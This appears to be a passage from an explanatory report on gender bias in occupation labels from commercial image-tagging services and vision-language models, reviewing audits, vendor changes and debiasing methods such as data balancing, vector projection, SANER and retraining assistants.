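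Whether Watson's labels were unfair to Black men depends on the fairness standard. If a service should infer only what a picture shows, someone in a grey T-shirt should get no occupation labels, and Watson came closest to that with Black men. But if everyone else gets flattering guesses such as "scientist" and "thinker", omitting them for one group suggests that its members are less likely to hold such roles. Removing the guesses for everyone would satisfy both standards.

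Other labels showed more familiar stereotypes. Clarifai applied the label "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Clarifai and Imagga labeled women's attractiveness more often than men's, and Google applied "beauty" to 32 people, all of them women. Microsoft tagged people in T-shirts as wearing neckties, an error that could mislead any program that uses such labels to guess a person's job.

### People describing the same faces

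In Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019), in *Social B(eye)as*, the same team compared the services with people. At least three crowd workers in India and three in the United States described each portrait in ten words or short phrases. The table counts the different labels that each group or service used:

| Source | Different labels | For occupations or roles | For race, nationality or religion |
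|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in India | 1,626 | 17 | 135 |
| Workers in the US | 1,567 | 11 | 86 |
| Watson | 75 | 14 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| Imagga | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 32 to 71 each | 0 | 0 |

Occupations and roles made up about 1% of the workers' vocabulary but 19% of Watson's. The 1% overstates how many jobs people named, because the category includes words such as "son" and "damsel". The instructions did not rule out guesses, since their example descriptions of a picture of a man and a camel included "traveler" and "love". When people can describe a face however they like, rather than being asked to name a job as in the surveys, they seem to name jobs much less readily than Watson did.

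The table counts distinct words, not how often they appeared, so it cannot show how many faces people labeled with an occupation. It also does not show that people were fairer than the services. People wrote freely about race, which the services almost never mentioned, and Barlas and colleagues classified a few of the people's labels, but none of the services' labels, as plainly racist or sexist.

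In *What makes an image tagger fair?* (2019), participants compared human and machine descriptions of pictures and chose the fairer one for a dating site. They generally preferred the human descriptions, except when the picture showed an "attractive" white person. Some cited accuracy as their reason, and others cited how objective the words were.

### What Google and Amazon changed

On 19 February 2020, Google Cloud Vision replaced gendered labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". Google's stated reason, in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The year before, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had found that services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*.

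Google's change applied only to gender labels, so Google could stop labeling Roybal-Allard a woman and still label her a television presenter. Some occupation labels also include a gender, and VentureBeat gives "military woman" as an example from systems such as Microsoft's. Google's reason for the change also applies to many occupations, but its release notes up to December 2024 record no similar removal of occupation labels.

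Google has replaced the model behind its labels at least twice since then. A new model became the default in December 2020, and Google Cloud announced another in August 2024. Either could have reduced the bias or introduced a different one. In its notes, Google describes the 2024 model as improved but gives no results for women and men. The 2020 figures may therefore not describe the current service, which needs its own audit.

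In July 2021, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, let customers view every label that Rekognition supports (AWS, 2021). This addressed a complaint by Kyriakou and colleagues that many services did not disclose their lists. Anyone can now check which occupations Rekognition can name before sending it a picture, although the list does not show who receives each label.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Labels adds 600 new labels, including landmarks* describes a later update that lets customers exclude particular labels or whole categories, such as "Person Description". A photo library could use this to block an occupation label it considers too risky. Customers can also change the confidence threshold, which AWS says is 55% by default. The CLIP test showed that such a choice can change who receives a label.

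The examples in Amazon's announcement often name an activity where a role would also fit. Rekognition labelled a picture of a diver "Scuba Diving", whereas the usual ImageNet list has "scuba diver". It labelled a picture of a cyclist "Cycling", with "Cyclist" as an alternative name. Labelling the activity is a sensible way to stay close to what a picture shows, and "cooking" would be safer than "chef" for someone at a stove. It helps less with a person in scrubs just standing in a corridor. The filters do not accept alternative names, so a customer who wanted to block "Cyclist" could do so only by blocking "Cycling".

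### Auditing an assistant

Most tests of generative models described earlier asked narrow questions, such as which of two jobs a person had. Schwemmer and colleagues' approach suggests a broader test for assistants such as GPT-4o or Gemini. An auditor could ask an assistant to describe photographs of women and men who do the same work, then compare how often the descriptions of each group mention a job, clothing or looks. This would detect selective descriptions even if every statement in them were true.

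The auditor would also need to ask directly about the person's job. A model can answer an open question neutrally and still favour one gender when it has to choose, as the open models tested by Marin-Llobet and colleagues did. Refusals should count as results, since they can also differ between groups. Volunteers with known jobs and no public profile would be better subjects than famous people, since an assistant might recognise a senator and name the job on that basis, or refuse to discuss the person.

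### What outsiders cannot see

Schwemmer and colleagues point out that only some Google employees know which data and design decisions went into Cloud Vision. An outside audit can show that women and men receive different labels, but it usually cannot show why. Cloud Vision never returned "bald" for the Congress portraits, although 3% of the men had no visible hair. The label may not have been on Google's list, the network may have given it a low score, or Google may have blocked it. Each explanation calls for a different fix, but the output looks the same in all three cases. A published label list like Amazon's can rule out the first explanation.

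If a tagging service returns only labels that score above 55%, an auditor cannot tell whether "nanny" scored 54% or zero for a photo of a congresswoman. OpenAI's researchers found CLIP's weaker associations because they could see all of its scores. The company behind an AI assistant may also add instructions that users cannot see, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether a cautious answer comes from the model's training or from an instruction that the company could remove at any time.

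Outsiders also cannot see what customers do with the labels. They cannot use an audit with 597 people in T-shirts to estimate how many women physicians are labeled "nurse" in a hospital's photo library. That number depends on the library's pictures, its threshold for accepting a label and whether anyone corrects the labels. The hospital could find out by comparing a sample of the labels with staff records.

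Companies can also change a service at any time, so an audit soon goes out of date, but repeating one is fairly easy. The Congress portraits are in the public domain, and Schwemmer and colleagues included them in their published materials. Barlas and colleagues also published the labels they collected in October 2018. Researchers could send the same portraits to the current services and compare the new labels with the old.

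## Attempts to correct the models

A company whose model treats women and men differently can change the training pictures, the vectors the model calculates, or the answers users see. Changing the training pictures is the most expensive option because the company has to train the model again.

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 contrastive models at Google DeepMind to find out how much balancing helps. Their procedure gives each pair of picture and text a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. It keeps as many pairs as it can while meeting two conditions:

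$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\,\big| \le \epsilon_R \qquad\qquad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\,\big| \le \epsilon_D$$

In the simplest case, $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $\pi$ is the desired share of women, and $y$ is 1 if the pair concerns a particular occupation. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and each $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The first condition balances the whole collection, and the second balances each occupation.

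With the 100 people in scrubs and a target of exactly half women, the procedure would keep 8 nurses and 16 physicians of each gender, or 48 pictures. Google's web collection lost only about 10% of its pairs, probably because most pairs are not about people at work.

The researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a preference for one gender when the picture gives no evidence of gender, such as matching a picture of a car with "man". Association bias is a difference in how strongly the model links women and men with an occupation. This second kind matters more for job labels.

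Balancing the training data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so a short final round of balanced training is a poor remedy for biased job labels. These results also suggest that if a customer trains a balanced model further on ordinary web pictures, representation bias could return quickly and association bias more slowly.

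Balancing occupations alone leaves indirect links in place, like the children in cooking pictures described earlier. For example, a model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which it has learned to link with men elsewhere. The researchers therefore also tried removing the correlation between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias, but association bias was worse than with balancing occupations alone, probably because the procedure could not meet so many conditions at once.

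They also trained SigLIP, a newer contrastive design, with and without balancing. The test used one picture of a man and one of a woman, and SigLIP had to pick the more likely nurse, for instance. The score is the difference between how often it picked each gender, and the table gives the largest score for any occupation:

| Test pictures | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
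| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (people in wider scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

After data balancing, the share of FairFace images for which SigLIP picked one gender fell from about 69% to about 65%, still far from even. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

Balancing the training data did little harm to the models' performance. In the older CLIP design, it improved classification but made image search worse, because it removed pictures of people. SigLIP, a newer design trained on cleaner data, improved slightly at both.

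Google used the same filtering for SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that one size of the original SigLIP matched random pictures with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time. SigLIP 2 favored one gender about 57% of the time. This is a large improvement in representation bias, but the paper gives no score for the association between gender and occupation. Since association bias is harder to remove, SigLIP 2's job labels may have improved much less.

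### Subtracting gender from a label

Few users can retrain a contrastive model, but anyone who runs one can alter the vectors of its labels. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, do this with a projection, which removes the part of a vector that points in a chosen direction:

$$P = I - A(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1}A^{\mathsf T}$$

The columns of $A$ are the vectors of texts about gender, such as "a photo of a female", and $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a label's vector by $P$ removes whatever it shares with those texts.

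CLIP's vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the first number represents gender, with positive values for women, and the second represents evidence about the job, with positive values for nurses. Then $A$ is (1, 0), and the projection sets the first number to zero. A picture of a woman who shows some sign of being a physician has the vector (0.8, −0.6):

| Label | Vector | Similarity to the picture | Vector after projection, rescaled to length 1 | New similarity |
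|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | (0, 1) | −0.60 |
| Physician | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.28 | (0, −1) | 0.60 |

Before the projection, her gender outweighs the evidence of her job, and the model labels her a nurse. Afterwards it labels her a physician. If the picture showed no sign of her job, its vector would be (1, 0), and after the projection both labels would have a similarity of zero. The model would no longer guess by gender, but it would have no basis for choosing either label.

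A few texts give only a rough estimate of the gender direction, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step that makes pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" more alike after the projection. They tested it on classifying hair colour in photographs of blond and dark-haired women and men. In a large version of CLIP, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 72.8% before correction, 71.1% with the projection alone and 76.1% with calibration. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2% with calibration.

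A projection also removes gender when the user has specified it. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, showed this with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. The share of pictures that matched prompts for a woman in a given job fell from 100% to 58% when the projection was applied. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) similarly notes that corrected generators often struggle to draw a male doctor on request. In a photo library, a search for "male nurse" could likewise be treated as a search for "nurse".

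SANER tries to change only texts that leave gender out. Its training works as follows:

1. A program replaces the gendered words in a caption, so that "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad".
2. It also writes one version with "woman" and one with "man".
3. A small network added to CLIP learns to adjust the neutral text's vector until it is equally similar to both gendered versions.
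4. Further penalties keep the original captions' vectors close to where they were and matched with their pictures.

SANER's training used about 170,000 captions and needed no labels for the people in the pictures. With SANER, every picture that Stable Diffusion generated matched the gender in the prompt.

### From faces to wider photographs

Hirota and colleagues compared SANER with the projection and with a learned prompt from 2022. They searched two picture collections with gender-neutral texts and measured how lopsided the top 1,000 results were. The table converts their average scores into the approximate share of the more common gender:

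| Correction to CLIP | Adjectives, faces | Occupations, faces | Occupations, wider photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Learned prompt | 57% | 67% | 59% |
| Projection | 58% | 73% | 57% |
| SANER | 55% | 58% | 55% |

A correction that works for adjectives such as "smart" may do little for occupations. The learned prompt, trained on adjectives, removed almost half of the skew for adjectives but only a tenth of it for occupations. Results on faces are also not a reliable guide to other photographs, since the projection increased the skew for occupations on faces but reduced it on the wider photographs. Hirota and colleagues describe the projection without calibration, which might have helped.

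Each of the wider photographs shows one person in a natural setting, not necessarily at work, so even this test does not cover nurses on a ward. There are also fewer wider photographs than faces, so the top 1,000 results are 20% of the wider photographs but only 9% of the faces. That difference alone could make the results for the wider photographs less lopsided.

All these methods change only the text, although the picture's vector also contains information about gender. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) corrected the image and text halves of models separately and tested how well the models matched pronouns to workers. In CLIP, correcting the image half removed the gap between women and men for pictures of one person, while in PaliGemma 2, a generative model, correcting the text half worked best. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found that which half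 was better to correct differed even between two versions of CLIP. Correcting both halves gave a result between the results of correcting either half alone, so developers cannot assume that the benefits of the two corrections add up.

### Fairer labels or weaker recognition?

A correction can lower a bias score simply by making the model worse at its task. Researchers usually check for this by measuring accuracy on ImageNet, which was 65.4% for the original CLIP, 65.2% with SANER and 64.1% with the learned prompt. But ImageNet's standard labels hardly cover people, so a correction could leave the model unable to distinguish "nurse" from "physician" without changing its ImageNet accuracy.

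Reducing gender bias in a model can also make it worse at matching pictures with captions. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) added two trainable vectors to the start of every text. A second network predicted a person's gender from how closely their picture matched texts such as "A photo of a smart person", and training adjusted the vectors to make those predictions fail. When this was the only training goal, gender skew fell by 69%, but the success rate for finding a picture from its caption fell from 85.9% to 64.2%.

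Berg and colleagues then added a second goal that rewarded correct matches between pictures and captions. Skew fell by 52%, and the success rate rose to 88.5%. The extra captions came from the same source as the test, which makes the rise less impressive. Training on those captions without any correction gave 90.6%, so the correction lowered the success rate by about 2 points.

In one test, correcting for gender also reduced racial skew by 40%. This is encouraging, since the correction could instead have moved errors from one group to another. However, gender skew fell by 69% in the same test, the same reduction as in the version trained only against the adversary, so some of the improvement for race may reflect worse matching.

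Corrections aimed at race can also fail. When Hirota and colleagues applied the projection to race, racial skew for occupations on FairFace rose by 31%, while SANER reduced it by 20%. Neither test shows whether a model that can no longer use gender relies more on age. Greater reliance on age is a real risk for medical jobs, because the large CLIP model tested on FACET already labelled older nurses "doctor" far more often than younger ones.

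The choice of occupations can also hide a loss of recognition. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* dropped "dental assistant" and "dental hygienist" from the list for its image-generation tests because they were too similar to "dentist". But the widest gap that Xiao and colleagues listed was between dentists and dental hygienists, so a test of corrections should include jobs this similar.

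### Retraining an assistant

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compared corrections for generative models, using five open assistants of 7 to 13 billion parameters and pictures with no visible sign of a job. The table gives averages for the five. MMBench is a general test of questions about pictures:

| Correction | Occupations with a significant gender gap | MMBench score |
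|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 60% |
| Added instruction not to judge people by appearance | 41% | 53% |
| Learned prompt | 15% | 24% |
| Removing a tenth of the language part | 33% | 38% |
| Retraining the whole language part | 29% | 45% |
| Training small added matrices (LoRA) | 38% | 54% |

Models with the learned prompt had the least bias, but they became much worse at answering questions about pictures. Retraining the language part roughly halved the number of biased occupations and reduced this ability less. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, removed less bias but preserved more of the ability.

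The averages combine very different results. Retraining nearly eliminated the occupation gaps in InternVL2-8B (2024), the most biased of the five models, but increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023), the least biased. MCML's *See, Don't Assume* (2025), a summary from a research centre where several of the researchers work, says that the changes nearly eliminated bias for skills and jobs, which is true of InternVL2-8B but not of the average.

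The summary also describes the training as encouraging neutral answers such as "unsure". The quantity that training minimised was

$$L = \big|\,p(\text{yes}) - 0.5\,\big| + \big|\,p(\text{no}) - 0.5\,\big|$$

The training goal is fully met when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, so "unsure" has a probability of zero. The researchers chose this goal because the models seldom gave "unsure" a high probability. In their examples, "unsure" became more likely after training, which they attribute to shuffling the answers among the letters A, B and C. But a model that met the goal perfectly would be equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a person was suited to nursing. This treats women and men alike, but it is a poor substitute for declining to answer.

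*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) changes how a model produces an answer but leaves the model itself as it is. As the name suggests, the method combines the model's probabilities for an input and for a version of that input with the gender changed. In the earlier example of dentists, a model gave "dentist" a probability of 85% for the man and 50% for the woman. A simple average would give 67.5% for both.

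A new method was tested on the matched pictures from GenderBias-VL, where each question has a correct occupation, so the same task measures both recognition and bias. The method reduced bias in LLaVA-1.5 from 23.2% to 7.9%. The second-best method, "explanation", left bias 1.7 times as high and reduced accuracy by 7.8%. The main uncertainty is how well the new method works on real photographs, where a program would have to produce the changed version reliably.

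### "Cannot tell" and "health worker"

Sometimes the best correction is a less specific answer. A developer could have the model answer "health worker" whenever its confidence in "nurse" or "physician" is too low. That label still separates the 100 people in scrubs from chefs and pilots, whereas "cannot tell" is safe but gives the user no information.

However, this can replace a gender gap in wrong labels with a gap in how often people receive the specific label. In the earlier example of a surgeon's headlamp, which was 20 times as common among physicians as among nurses, a model that also used gender would give "physician" a probability of about 98% for a man wearing one, but only 86% for a woman. With a threshold of 90%, the man would be labeled "physician" and the woman "health worker". Both labels could be correct, so a test that counted only wrong labels would miss the difference. Testers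 should therefore also compare how often women and men in the same job receive the specific label.

Removing gender from the calculation would help. The odds of nurse to physician would then start at 60 to 40 for everyone, and the headlamp would make the model 93% confident in "physician" for both people, which is enough to pass the threshold. Broader labels therefore work best together with a correction to the model.

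Generative models seldom choose "unsure" even when it is an option, so they would also need training or firm instructions to give such answers.

### Deleting a label

A developer can also remove a job from the label list, as Google did with gender labels. This makes sense for jobs like philanthropist or epidemiologist, which usually have no visible signs. Users lose little, because most of the labels would have been guesses. They would lose much more if the developer removed "firefighter", because clothing and equipment often identify firefighters.

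Deletion can also create new errors. If a developer deletes "nurse" from CLIP's list but leaves "physician", CLIP may label all 60 nurses in scrubs as physicians. The developer would also have to delete similar jobs or add "health worker". A search program that compares pictures with whatever the user types has no list to edit, so the company would have to block "nurse" as a query.

Someone searching a photo library for "nurse" would then find only those of the 60 nurses whose captions named the job. The missing photos would include nurses with legible badges, whom a good model could label correctly. If the library treated "nurse" as a search for "health worker", it would return all the nurses, but also the physicians.

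Re-ranking search results is a milder alternative. Dash (2023), in *Fairness in Image Search*, reordered the top 100 pictures for each of ten occupations to balance relevance against an even gender mix. The new order was fairer than the baselines, with comparable relevance. However, a program has to guess each person's gender first, and the labels stay the same.

Re-ranking does not help a blind person who hears a description of one picture. If "nurse" is deleted from that description, how much information the person loses depends on what replaces it. A description of the clothing and setting preserves most of the evidence a sighted viewer has, while "a person" preserves almost none.
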